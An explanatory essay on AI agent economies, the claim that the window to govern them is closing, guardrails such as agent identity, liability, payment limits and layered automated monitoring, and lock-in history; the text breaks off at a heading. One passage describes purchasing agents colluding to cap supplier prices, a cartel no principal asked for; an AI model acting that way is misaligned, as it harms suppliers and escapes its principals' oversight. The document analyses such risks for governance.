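# Will the window for governing AI agents close? Adoption timescales and the case for acting now

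## AI agents, agent economies and the claim that time to govern them is short

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and taking actions, with little human direction at each step. Most current agents combine a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, with an ordinary computer program. The program gives the model a goal, carries out the action specified in the model's output (such as a web search or a payment), feeds the result back to the model, and repeats the cycle until the task is complete or a person steps in. Agents began to join the older chat tools at the end of 2024, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

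An agent economy is an economic layer in which AI agents transact and coordinate with one another and with people on a large scale. Some researchers and institutes argue that such an economy needs rules now because the window for making them is closing. The window for a safeguard is the period in which governments, standards bodies or companies can still introduce it at an acceptable cost. The argument often takes up only a few sentences in a text mostly about something else, and it mixes claims about technology, economics and law that could each be true or false independently.

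### Booking a trip with a chatbot and with an agent

Suppose someone in Chicago wants to spend a weekend in New York. They ask a chatbot, which suggests flights, a neighbourhood to stay in and a plan for Saturday. The traveller then opens the airline's site, picks the dates, enters a card number and books the flight. If the chatbot names the wrong airport, the mistake does no harm unless the traveller fails to notice it.

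With an agent, the traveller supplies the goal and perhaps a budget, and the software does the clicking. In November 2026 four companies announced that they had done this with a real ticket, according to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026). An agent from the company Booked AI fetched live fares from a major airline through Travelport, a network that connects airlines to sellers. The user looked over the flight and the fare in a chat and approved that particular booking at that price. The agent then started a payment through Mastercard with a token, a stand-in for the card number. The number itself stayed in a vault at the fourth company, Basis Theory, and the agent never saw it. After the payment went through, Travelport's systems and the airline's own made the reservation and issued the ticket. (This was a demonstration. The companies have not named the airline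 or the price, or given a date for a public launch.)

Unlike the chatbot, the agent moved money. Andrew Jordan, Travelport's chief technology officer, said that people need much more trust once they commit money. Mills (2026) reported this in *Seeking Value*, from a video series that Travelport's partner Cognizant presented. Jordan thought the hardest part was looking after a trip once it goes wrong, with delayed and rerouted flights.

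The November booking is also a fairly tame example, since a person approved the one step that mattered. Other companies want to hand over more. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Glenn Fogel, the chief executive of Booking Holdings, imagined an agent that would foresee a cancelled flight and need a single "yes" to rebook the trip, claim the refund and order a rental car. The agent his company released in September, Lola, can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants (Dent, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*, 2026). American Express Global Business Travel connected its corporate booking service to Anthropic's assistant Claude in July (PYMNTS, *Amex Lets Claude Book Corporate Travel*, 2026). In August, Corry reported that Google had begun a limited test of hotel booking by agents in the United States (*Google confirms Agentic hotel booking testing as Booking Holdings consolidates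 B2B units*, 2026).

But on 11 November, the day before the Travelport announcement, United Airlines banned unauthorised outside agents from booking flights, checking passengers in or changing their accounts. United cited security risks and possible breaches of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026). The article also named Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots as agents that many consumers already use to research and buy things.

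Travel is the standard example because everybody understands it, but it understates what agents can do. They now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Finance firms are more cautious. Trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, according to an official's speech on the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) website. The speaker added that this "could change quickly".

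### What a guardrail is

A guardrail is a rule, technical standard or institution that limits what agents may do or determines who is responsible for what they do. Guardrails vary widely, and the trip to New York illustrates four kinds.

An airline that receives an order from a piece of software will want to know whose software it is and what the owner has allowed it to do, which requires some form of agent identity. The law professor Gillian Hadfield made an early case for this in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* (Hadfield, 2024), pointing out that a new business must register a name, an address and somebody whom others can sue, while an agent can start doing business anywhere. Hadfield wanted agents to register before they take part in online transactions, and anyone dealing with an agent to check its registration. It is hard to decide what to register, because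 software can be copied freely and one agent can run in two places at once. Hadfield thought the law could define what counts as a single agent, as it does for companies. Meanwhile, businesses have started on private versions of agent identity. The travel company eDreams ODIGEO announced in July 2026 that it was using a protocol and a directory from Visa to recognise verified agents.

Suppose the agent books the wrong week and the fare is non-refundable. Liability law decides who bears the loss. Hadfield doubted that courts would reliably assign it to whoever set the agent going. Courts tend to hold people responsible for what they should have foreseen, and nobody can foresee much of what an opaque system will do over several months of unsupervised trading. One remedy is a statute that makes a named person or firm legally responsible for each agent. A more drastic one is to let people sue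 the agent itself, as they can sue a corporation, and to require that it hold assets to pay with. ITU also describes a proposal to reduce liability for firms that log and disclose what their agents do.

Limits on payments are the most mechanical of the four. In the Travelport demonstration, Mastercard's system tied the payment to the user's approval, so a different flight or price would have stopped the transaction, and any later purchase needed a new approval. ITU gives another example from 2025, a toolkit from the payments company Stripe that lets a language model generate a single-use virtual card.

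Monitoring is meant to catch harms that no single transaction reveals. The usual precedent is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another helped bring down the American stock market for about 15 minutes. Human supervisors are too slow to handle such events alone. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a system with three tiers. Automated overseers watch the market and flag anomalies, a second automated layer can freeze an account or a transaction while it gathers data, and human experts take only the novel or high-stakes cases. The whole system relies on tamper-proof records of what agents did.

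These four guardrails don't share a timetable. Card networks are already building payment limits, since they can change their own systems without waiting for a legislature, but they can't change the law of negligence. Any claim that the window for governing agents is closing therefore needs to specify which guardrail it refers to.

### The claim in its authors' words

The monitoring proposal comes from Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), whose paper *Virtual Agent Economies* also contains the fullest statement of the window claim. They write in a personal capacity, and Google DeepMind has not adopted their views. Unless something changes, they expect "the accidental emergence of a vast, and likely permeable" agent economy, where permeable means that trouble among the agents can spill over into the wider economy. They say there is "today an opportunity" to design its rules and incentives.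 They conclude that society can either retrofit agents into systems that the agents "will inevitably fracture" or seize "a fleeting opportunity" to build better ones.

The paper calls the accidental agent economy an assumption and offers no forecast to support it. It does argue that this default would be hard to change, because no single company or government controls how closely agents mix with the human economy and many parties would have to act together. The paper also doesn't specify how long the "fleeting" opportunity will last, so a reader who expects two years and a reader who expects twenty can both agree with the claim.

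In 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published an essay by Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva on AI agents and international security. Their main worry is what happens when agents from different developers interact. No framework required developers to test for this together, or even enabled them to. They write that the window for responsible deployment "may soon close" and that adding safety measures after a technology has spread is "often costly and cumbersome".

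Boulanin and colleagues agree with the DeepMind group up to this point, but they also insist that large-scale deployment is "not inevitable, but a choice". They argue that policymakers and prospective users still have time to ask whether agents are a good idea at all, above all in infrastructure, the life sciences and defence. Tomašev and colleagues, by contrast, treat the arrival of an agent economy as settled and ask how to design it. If adoption is a choice, then people can keep the window open by slowing adoption as well as by making rules faster.

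The 2026 statements are more urgent but offer less argument. Johnny Ayers wrote for the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in January that the agent economy is already here and that governments and standards bodies "must act now". In *AI agents could be worth $236 billion by 2034*, Ayers calls for "Know Your Agent" checks, modelled on the identity checks that banks run on customers. Ayers is the chief executive of Socure, which sells identity verification, and the Forum states that the views are the author's alone. This commercial interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it makes Ayers's claims weak evidence that the deadline is real. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), published in May, is more measured. It covers what organisations must do about their own agents, chiefly defining when an agent may act and enforcing those limits as systems change. It also warns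 that many agents built on one model can share one weakness.

### Five premises

None of these authors sets the argument out step by step. Laid out in full, it needs something like this:

1. *Scale.* Agents will carry a large share of economic activity.
2. *Speed.* This will happen soon.
3. *Entrenchment.* Once it has happened, rules will be much harder to set, because investment, habits and interests will have grown up around the technology.
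4. *Lead time.* Rules take so long to make that the work must start now.
5. *Knowledge.* People know enough today to write rules that are better than none.

The conclusion is that work on rules for agents should start now. People who reject a premise will reach different conclusions depending on which one they reject, and much of the misunderstanding in this debate seems to arise because they don't say which.

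If agents never spread beyond research assistance and supervised bookings, existing contract and consumer law might cope with most of what they do, and new institutions for an agent economy would be unnecessary. Part of the case for acting now would still hold, because SIPRI's worry about agents in a pathogen laboratory or a military network doesn't depend on how much of the economy agents account for.

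If AI agents spread more slowly than expected, the need to govern them will become urgent later, but the rest of the argument still holds. Experts' estimates of the timing differ by decades. Hadfield wrote in 2024 that the public "really don't know" how far off a world full of agents is, and that only the companies building them were in a position to know.

The claim that the window will close assumes entrenchment, meaning that rules become harder to set as a technology spreads. Entrenchment is half of what scholars of technology call the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology is easiest to steer before anyone knows where it is going. If rules were as easy to set later as now, fast adoption would be no reason to hurry, and regulators could wait for harms to appear and then respond. The payment tools are a small piece of evidence against the strongest form of this assumption.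 ITU described financial technology firms in 2025 as rushing to retrofit their infrastructure for agents, and by late 2026 some of it worked. But few purchases went through agents at the time, which made retrofitting easier.

Lead time gets the least argument of the five, and it can't do anything by itself. What counts is how it compares with speed. Say the window for some guardrail closes in *T* years and the guardrail takes *L* years to bring into force. The latest safe moment to start is then *T* − *L* years from now. Take a liability statute that needs three years. If the window closes in ten, legislators can spend seven of them watching. If it closes in four, they have one. If it closes in two, they are already too late for that statute, and "start now" is the wrong advice: they would do better to look for a quicker guardrail or a way to slow adoption. United needed no legislature for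 its ban, so for a rule of that kind *L* is probably tiny. (The figures for the statute are only for illustration.)

Rejecting the knowledge premise weakens the argument most, because it can reverse the conclusion. If one of the other four premises is wrong, acting too early mostly wastes some effort. But if nobody yet knows how agents will behave in a market, an early rule may be worse than none, and bad rules also become hard to remove once interests form around them. Partnership on AI's *Preparing for AI Agent Governance* takes roughly this position, recommending that policymakers prepare now but focus on gathering evidence, through testbeds and supervised trials, ahead of prescriptive regulation.

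The DeepMind group is closer to that position than its closing words suggest. Tomašev and colleagues call controlled pilots an "indispensable prerequisite" for policy on large-scale deployment, and want gradual rollouts with the support of everyone affected. That process would be slow, even though they present the opportunity to act as fleeting. Hadfield's first step is better suited to how little is known. Before any scheme for agents, Hadfield would have governments require developers to register their most powerful models, so that officials can at least see what is coming.

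## What would count as the arrival of an agent economy

Ayers writes that the agent economy is already here, while others expect it to take decades. Their estimates differ partly because they disagree about technology and business, and partly because they mean different events by its arrival.

Nobody can say how soon an agent economy will arrive without first defining it, and figures from the 2026 shopping season suggest how much the definition matters. Landymore reported in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026) that agents placed about $20 million of orders through the payment company Stripe from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. The software company Salesforce had forecast $75.8 billion of "AI-driven sales" for Cyber Week, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce Data* (2026). Stripe handles only part of online shopping, and forecasts can be wrong, but most of a gap that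 size has to come from differences in what each company counts.

### Six thresholds

At least six events could count as the arrival of agents in some line of business, and an outsider could in principle check each of them:

1. *Capability.* Agents can do the task. To check, give agents the task under realistic conditions and count how often they get it right.
2. *Products.* Customers can get an agent that does the task. To check, try to sign up for one.
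3. *Use.* Organisations or households use agents for the task in ordinary life. Surveys and transaction records show how many do, and how often.
4. *Authority.* Agents may commit money or sign for somebody who hasn't approved that particular deal. To check, find out who gave the final approval.
5. *Agent counterparties.* Agents deal mostly with other agents. To check, measure what share of their dealings, by value, has an agent on the other side.
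6. *Dependence.* The economy could not easily do without them. To check, look at what stops during an outage and how long people need to take over.

Crossing one threshold doesn't guarantee crossing the next. Meta's agent Muse, launched in September 2026, can browse, choose and check out. But Sataua reported in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (2026) that most consumers say they don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money.

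Published definitions of an agent economy set quite different thresholds. *Agentic Web* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes an internet where people remain the "end users" and agents become the "mid users" that browse, negotiate and buy. Its definition includes continuous dealing between agents. *The Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes an economy on blockchains (shared ledgers that no single party controls), has a much stricter definition. Its agents have identities independent of any human operator, hold their own wallets and own assets. Muse spends its user's money, so it would not meet that definition however many people used it.

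### Why authority, counterparties and dependence matter most

The first three thresholds matter for some dangers. The harm SIPRI worries about, from agents in a pathogen laboratory, could happen with little more than a capable agent and one careless user. But the last three thresholds make the most difference to rules about economic life.

When an agent only recommends things, the law applies much as before, because a person still makes the contract. Once the agent commits the money, somebody has to establish who allowed it. According to PYMNTS's *Agentic Payments Are About to Break the Meaning of an Authorized Transaction* (2026), Troy Mann of the financial technology company FIS said the coming questions are who gave the machine permission to spend and whether the bank can prove it.

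The technical standard *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two modes for purchases made through an agent. In "Human Present" mode, the user sees the final order and approves both it and the payment. In "Human Not Present" mode, the user signs a set of constraints in advance, such as running shoes in a certain size for under $100. The agent then puts together an order and signs it with its own cryptographic key, and the shop and the payment companies check the order against the constraints before accepting it. The share of orders in the second mode would be a good measure of agents' authority, if payment companies published it.

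Authority also comes in degrees. Financial technology firms are building corporate cards for agents with anything from permission for a single transaction to a recurring budget, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026). An agent can stay within its card's limit and still exceed its authority. (A $500 limit leaves open whether the agent may spend the $500 on office chairs.)

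When agents deal mostly with one another, the people they act for may never learn what happened. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) points out that a purchasing agent told to find the lowest price could agree with other buyers' agents to cap what they pay suppliers, and this would create a buyers' cartel that no buyer had asked for.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents running on the company's Claude models bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees for a week in December 2025, with no human approval of any deal. The company ran four parallel versions of the market. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting a weaker model, which got worse prices. The weaker model sold a broken folding bike for $38, while the stronger model sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. The employees didn't seem to notice the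 difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave the stronger model's deals an average of 4.05 and the weaker model's 4.06. The volunteers were colleagues trading cheap household goods, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that better models are worth having. If the result holds elsewhere, a regulator who waits for complaints will get very few.

Speed makes this harder to supervise. Tomašev and colleagues think it plausible that bargaining between personal assistants will accelerate until it resembles the high-frequency trading behind the 2010 flash crash.

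Dependence on agents is the threshold most closely tied to the closing of the window for governing them. As long as businesses can switch their agents off and go back to phones and web forms, a regulator can suspend a harmful practice with little disruption. Once businesses can no longer do that, the same order might leave shops without deliveries.

An agent economy can arrive before the window closes, because it requires agents to be widely used, hold real authority and deal extensively with each other, but it doesn't require dependence on them. Between those two points, regulators could observe the agent economy and act while changes are still easy to make. Nobody knows how long that period would last. For some guardrails it may not exist at all, because technical standards can become hard to change while a product still has few users.

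### Origin and permeability

Tomašev and colleagues sort agent economies differently, by origin and permeability. An agent economy may be planned, or it may emerge unplanned as people adopt agents. Its permeability is how far shocks pass between the agent markets and the human economy.

Project Deal included both kinds of planned market. After one of its four markets, the employees met and exchanged the goods, so the agents' mistakes had consequences. For example, one employee now owns two identical snowboards. That market was planned and permeable. The other three existed only for the study and nobody carried out their deals, so they were planned and almost impermeable.

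When Muse buys from ordinary online shops, it acts in an economy that is unplanned, because nobody designed a separate market for it, and permeable, because its mistakes are charged to real credit cards. Tomašev and colleagues expect this kind of economy by default, and they acknowledge that in its pure form it amounts to agents taking part in the existing economy.

An economy that is both unplanned and impermeable is hard to find. The nearest case is probably in *AI Agent Economics* (2026), which describes simulations where agents had scarce resources and needed energy to keep running. Without economic instructions, they began to produce things, exchange resources and negotiate over access to opportunities. But researchers deliberately built the simulated world, so only the trade inside it was unplanned. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that some separation might arise unplanned outside the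 laboratory if people and AI systems found it awkward to do business with each other.

Permeability is the more useful dimension for governance, because people can still change it after an economy has started. One option Tomašev and colleagues discuss is a special currency for agents. Regulators would supervise its exchange for ordinary money, so that a crash in the agents' market would not spread directly to the rest of the economy. A fully sealed agent economy would be no use to anyone outside it, and partial insulation gets harder as agents handle a larger share of activity. By the time an economy depends on its agents, it has lost most of its protection from their failures, so anyone who wants insulation needs to build it before then.

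### Unscripted and unrestricted interactions

*The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes unscripted interactions between agents from unrestricted ones. An interaction is unscripted if the agents can work out a deal in ordinary language, without a fixed form or menu. It is unrestricted if nobody limits which other agents they may deal with. The first depends on technical progress and the second on how markets work and who governs them, so agents may be able to deal with each other long before anyone lets them.

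Most agents in 2025 had neither. Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus could discuss Amazon's products with customers, but other companies' agents could not connect to it. General-purpose agents got around this by clicking through websites as a person would. That limits what they can ask for, however good the model is. A caterer may be willing to cook almost anything, but an agent using a basic contact form can only fill in the boxes and wait for a call back.

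By late 2026, Shopify, whose software runs many online stores, had opened those stores to Muse, while Amazon had blocked Muse from its site, as Albu reported in *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* (2026). United also bans outside agents. A better model wouldn't lift either ban, so a forecast of agents' capabilities isn't enough to predict when they will mostly deal with one another.

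Rothschild and colleagues see two ways an agent economy could develop. A few large companies might run "agentic walled gardens", much like today's app stores, or any agent might deal with any other on an open "web of agents". Which one develops affects how long guardrails take to introduce. The owner of a walled garden can screen its agents, insure users against mistakes and impose a new limit as quickly as it can change its software. It can also use that power to take a large share of the profits, and it may have no interest in the limits the public needs. An open web would spread power more widely, but many companies and governments would have to agree on its standards first.

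### What the available statistics measure

Statistics on AI adoption mostly cover the early thresholds. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy* (a different work with the same title), propose three levels of measurement. At Level 1 (AI use), a firm uses AI tools in at least one business function. At Level 2 (AI integration), the tools are part of recurring processes that people still control. At Level 3 (agentic delegation), agents, robots or automatic protocols take over some of the work of preparing, executing, checking or coordinating, while people can still audit and override them. They conclude that the public figures they use mainly capture Level 1 and partly Level 2. A rising share of firms that use AI is therefore good evidence that use is spreading, but very weak evidence that firms are giving agents more authority.

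To measure delegation, they suggest that researchers collect figures within each sector, including how many AI-assisted decisions a person reviews, how often people override the system, how many automated decisions people later reverse, and how often the software connections between systems fail. Some of these figures would be ambiguous alone. If staff almost never override their agents, the agents may be excellent or the staff may have stopped checking. A high rate of later reversals would point to the second explanation. Records of failures would help measure dependence if they also listed what stopped working. None of the proposed figures covers the share of dealings that have an agent on both sides, so the counterparties threshold would need its own measure.

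### Four hard cases

High-frequency trading programs buy and sell in fractions of a second without human approval, often in reaction to one another, and stock markets would probably struggle without them. They arguably met the last three thresholds years ago. They are far simpler than current AI agents and do only one kind of work, so a definition that requires an agent to pursue varied goals with varied tools would exclude them. Even so, they show that a program needs very little general intelligence to hold authority or become hard to remove, so agents could reach those thresholds soon even if AI progresses slowly.

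*From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) names coding as one of the first fields where firms have begun to rebuild their work around agents. People move towards framing problems and editing, and agents increasingly coordinate the work among themselves. A firm whose code is mostly written by agents clearly meets the first three thresholds. Whether it meets the fourth depends on whether a person reviews the code before it goes live. If someone does, the agents have committed the firm to nothing. If no one does, the agents have real authority even though they have spent no money. The firm may also come to depend on them if its staff no longer understand the code well enough to maintain it. The economy as a whole becomes dependent only if many firms are in the same position.

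The shopping assistant Muse can keep comparing gifts after a user closes the app, but the user must approve each purchase separately, even with a saved payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Muse therefore doesn't meet the authority threshold. This is easy to miss in the sales data, because Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) includes Muse's orders in its count of those that an agent completes from finding the product to paying for it. That count can grow very fast while agents gain no authority. If users came to approve everything within a second, the agent would be making the decisions in practice, and the test would have to include how often people refuse.

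The fifth threshold should count only dealings between agents that act for different people or organisations. A haulage firm might give each warehouse an agent and have the agents bid against one another for its lorries. They would deal only with other agents, so on a literal reading they would fully meet the threshold. But the firm owns both sides of every deal, so no property changes hands. No outsider can be cheated in the bidding, and the firm is responsible for the result, as it would be for a spreadsheet error. The narrower threshold would exclude this firm and still include Project Deal.

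Project Deal also shows that the thresholds can be crossed in an unexpected order. Its agents had authority and dealt only with other agents, even though nobody could buy the service and sales in the whole market totaled just over $4,000.

| Case | Capability | Products | Use | Authority | Agent counterparties (different owners) | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading algorithms | Yes, for one narrow task | Yes, or built in-house | Yes | Yes | To a large extent | Probably, in stock markets |
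| Firm whose code is mostly written by agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if code goes live unreviewed | No | Perhaps the firm, not the economy |
| Shopping assistant that needs a click (Muse) | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a small scale | No | No, mostly ordinary shops | No |
| Company's agents that deal only with each other | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes, in that firm | Only over the firm's own resources | No | Perhaps the firm, not the economy |
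| Project Deal | Yes | No | 69 people for one week | Yes | Yes | No |

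## How a chance to set rules closes, and how it can reopen

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, described the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The effects of a new technology are hard to foresee because few people use it, and by the time those effects are clear, "change has become expensive, difficult, and time-consuming".

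Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was to keep technologies flexible, change them in small steps and avoid designs that would be hard to correct. People often cite the dilemma as a reason to regulate early, but early rules rest on the same poor knowledge as early designs, so they will often be wrong too. If Collingridge was right, the best early guardrails for agents may be the ones that make later guardrails easy to add.

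Change gets harder mainly because of five mechanisms: network effects, habits and skills, sunk investment, interest groups and dependence. The dilemma itself doesn't cover these causes or how fast they act. Their speeds differ, and some apply to agents much more than others.

### Network effects

A technology has network effects when each new user makes it more valuable to the others. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist Brian Arthur (1983) explains how chance can then determine which technology becomes the standard. He imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once enough drivers happen to favor one side, everyone else joins them. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, and paying a few drivers to switch afterwards would not change the outcome.

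Arthur's model of competing technologies works the same way, as a small example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose each bank and shop must choose between two payment protocols for agents, A and B. Banks prefer A and shops prefer B. To each adopter, its preferred protocol is worth 10 and the other 7.5, and each protocol is worth 1 more for every earlier adopter it has. Banks and shops choose one at a time in random order, and each keeps whichever protocol is worth more to it when it chooses.

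| Arrival | Adopter | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bank | 10 | 7.5 | A |
| 2 | Shop | 8.5 | 10 | B |
| 3 | Bank | 11 | 8.5 | A |
| 4 | Bank | 12 | 8.5 | A |
| 5 | Bank | 13 | 8.5 | A |
| 6 | Shop | 11.5 | 11 | A |
| 7 | Shop | 12.5 | 11 | A |

The sixth adopter is a shop. Shops prefer B, but this one chooses A, as will every later adopter, because A's lead of three outweighs that preference (7.5 + 3 is more than 10). If three shops had arrived first, B would have won, even with the same adopters and preferences. Each protocol starts with a 50% chance of winning, and on average one of them gains a decisive lead after nine adoptions. If each earlier adopter added 2 instead of 1, a lead of two would be enough and the average would fall to four. Strong network effects can therefore settle a standard when it still has very few users.

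Suppose a regulator prefers B because it keeps better records of what agents did. When the sixth adopter arrives, a subsidy of just over 0.5 would win that shop for B and make the outcome uncertain again. After 100 adoptions, 99 of them on A, the next shop would get 106.5 from A and 11 from B, so the regulator would have to pay more than 95.5 to win over that one shop. This is why Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies can't easily undo lock-in, where a market stays with one technology because the alternatives can no longer attract adopters.

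The model makes the strong assumptions that adopters can't wait, look ahead or switch later, and that nobody owns either technology. Arthur also noted that if the gains from further adoption eventually run out, both technologies can survive.

### The objection that harmful lock-in is rare

Two other economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, think the argument depends mostly on those assumptions. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they accept that early choices often last but deny that this usually does avoidable harm. The winner may be as good as the loser, or worse in a way that nobody could have known. They count lock-in as an avoidable mistake only if a better option was available, people could have known it was better, and the market still failed to choose it.

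Liebowitz and Margolis expect that combination to be rare, because anyone who knows about the better option can profit from it. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, but B improves faster and is the better choice if more than 50 people will adopt. Adopters who look only at their own payoff will all choose A. But if somebody owns B, they can pay early adopters and recover the money from later ones. With 100 adopters expected, Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that B's owner could profitably spend up to 2,090 on these payments and A's owner only 1,450, so B should win.

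Their best historical case is the video recorder. Sony brought out Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. VHS machines went on sale there in the summer of 1977 with a recording time of four hours, against two for Betamax. They outsold Betamax within months, despite Sony's head start in a market with network effects.

This argument is a good reply to the idea that luck usually decides which products win, but it is weaker for guardrails. Buyers noticed the recording time and paid for it. Most guardrails protect somebody other than the user, so the user has little reason to pay extra for a protocol that includes them. Many agent protocols are also open standards, with no owner who could subsidise early adopters and recoup the money later. Markets may therefore be bad at replacing protocols that leave no record of who did what, even if they are good at replacing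 bad keyboards.

### Habits and skills

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous example. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, describes how Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, rearranged the keys of an early typewriter by trial and error to stop its typebars from jamming. Remington, the arms manufacturer, took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were probably only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival designs already avoided the jamming. But in the late 1880s typists began to learn touch typing, and they learned it on Remington's layout. Rearranging a machine's keys was much cheaper than retraining a typist, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began offering QWERTY as well.

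David considered QWERTY the wrong standard. US Navy experiments in the 1940s had apparently shown that retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout would pay for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis tracked down the Navy's report and criticized it in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak's layout and 18 on QWERTY, but it measured the two groups differently. One difference cut the QWERTY group's recorded improvement by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, was the Navy's top expert on time-and-motion studies and reportedly ran the experiment. *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) goes further and finds that QWERTY and its foreign variants suited their users' needs very well.

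QWERTY is thus weak evidence that markets get stuck with bad products, but good evidence that a standard can outlast the reason for it. The second point matters more for governance, because a regulator who wants to change a standard has to overcome the difficulty of switching even if users are happy with what they have.

Learned skills should lock in agents less than they locked in keyboard layouts. Each typist had to retrain to switch layouts, whereas a company can update all its agents at once, and coding agents can probably do much of the work of moving software from one protocol to another. Human skills are harder to replace, and a firm whose buyers stop negotiating for several years can't restore their judgement with a software update.

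### Investment, interests and dependence

Firms will keep using an old technology as long as running it costs less than buying and running a replacement. A guardrail is therefore harder to introduce if it would greatly reduce the value of what they have already bought or built. Data centres can run agents with or without identity checks, so even enormous spending on them does little to close the window for such checks. Software that connects thousands of shops to one protocol is a much smaller investment, but it would lose value if a new rule required a different protocol.

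Large general investments have a political effect, though, because their owners need the revenue. The historian Thomas Hughes studied this in the German chemical industry. By the 1920s, IG Farben had engineers and plants that specialised in high-pressure chemistry. It looked for new uses for them and chose to make petrol from coal. When cheap oil made the project uneconomic, the company sought state support, and in December 1933 it signed a contract with the Nazi government that guaranteed the price of its fuel.

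Hughes used the term "technological momentum" to describe how society shapes a technology while it is young, but the technology increasingly shapes society as it gathers organisations, skills and money. American cities that grew up with the car are laid out differently from older ones, and no traffic law will change that. But a technology can lose momentum. Fear of nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 helped stop its expansion in the United States, although the industry was large and had invested heavily.

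Some interest groups support guardrails. Companies that sell identity checks for agents want rules that require these checks, and will defend those rules once they exist. Dependence on agents more clearly works against guardrails, since even a regulator with full legal powers will hesitate to suspend agents that businesses can't do without.

### Which agent protocols lead, and who governs them

Two protocols for connecting agents have pulled ahead. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects AI models to outside tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets agents built by different companies find one another and hand over tasks. IBM merged its rival protocol into A2A that August, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. By April 2026 more than 150 organisations supported A2A, and it worked with the main cloud platforms of Google,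 Microsoft and Amazon, as announced in the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). (An organisation can support a standard without using it much, so the number says little about traffic.)

The same body is due to govern both MCP and A2A. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 with MCP as one of its first projects. Its top-tier members were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Linux Foundation (2025). Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported in August that A2A was moving there too. David Nalley, an Amazon Web Services director, chairs the governing board (Nalley, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, February 2026). The foundation had 190 member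 organisations by May, and the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) lists the US Army, the government of New South Wales and Consumer Reports among the new associate members. Public bodies and consumer groups have therefore joined, but the companies that build and host agents have the most prominent seats.

Both protocols are still changing. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes the July 2026 version as a break with the earlier standard. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) explains that A2A's first stable version, from March 2026, changed the format of its messages, so developers have to revise all the software they wrote to read them. That version also introduced signed "agent cards", which let one agent check another's identity cryptographically, and a way for agents to agree on which version of the protocol to use. The signed cards are a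 guardrail that A2A's developers added eleven months after launch. Letting agents agree on a version makes the next change easier, which is close to what Collingridge recommended.

One critic of early standardisation, quoted by InfoQ (2025), doubted that MCP was mature enough to build a foundation around. The redesign seven months later suggests this doubt was reasonable, but it also shows that the protocol could still change after the foundation was set up.

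Payment standards are less settled. In April, Bloomberg's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) described x402, a protocol that lets software pay instantly without a person, as one of at least two standards competing to handle such payments. The foundation that governs x402 began work in July with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Google and Stripe, according to the Linux Foundation. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) argues that no single protocol is likely to win and that several will form layers of one system. Visa, Mastercard and Ant International are also trying to make their agent protocols work together, according to McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026).

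If they succeed, Arthur's model gives a different result. In the example above, every earlier adopter would add 1 to the value of both protocols, so banks would stay with A and shops with B, whichever protocol had the early lead. But if an order can cross from one protocol to another, the check that protects it may only be as strong as the weaker protocol's.

Email shows the risk of leaving identity verification until later. The 1982 standard let senders put any address in the "from" line. Engineers published two of the main remedies in 2006 and 2007, but senders had little reason to adopt them while most recipients accepted unverified mail. That changed only when Google and Yahoo, which run enormous numbers of mailboxes, began to require the remedies from bulk senders in February 2024, 42 years after the original standard.

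### Identity, platforms and permeability

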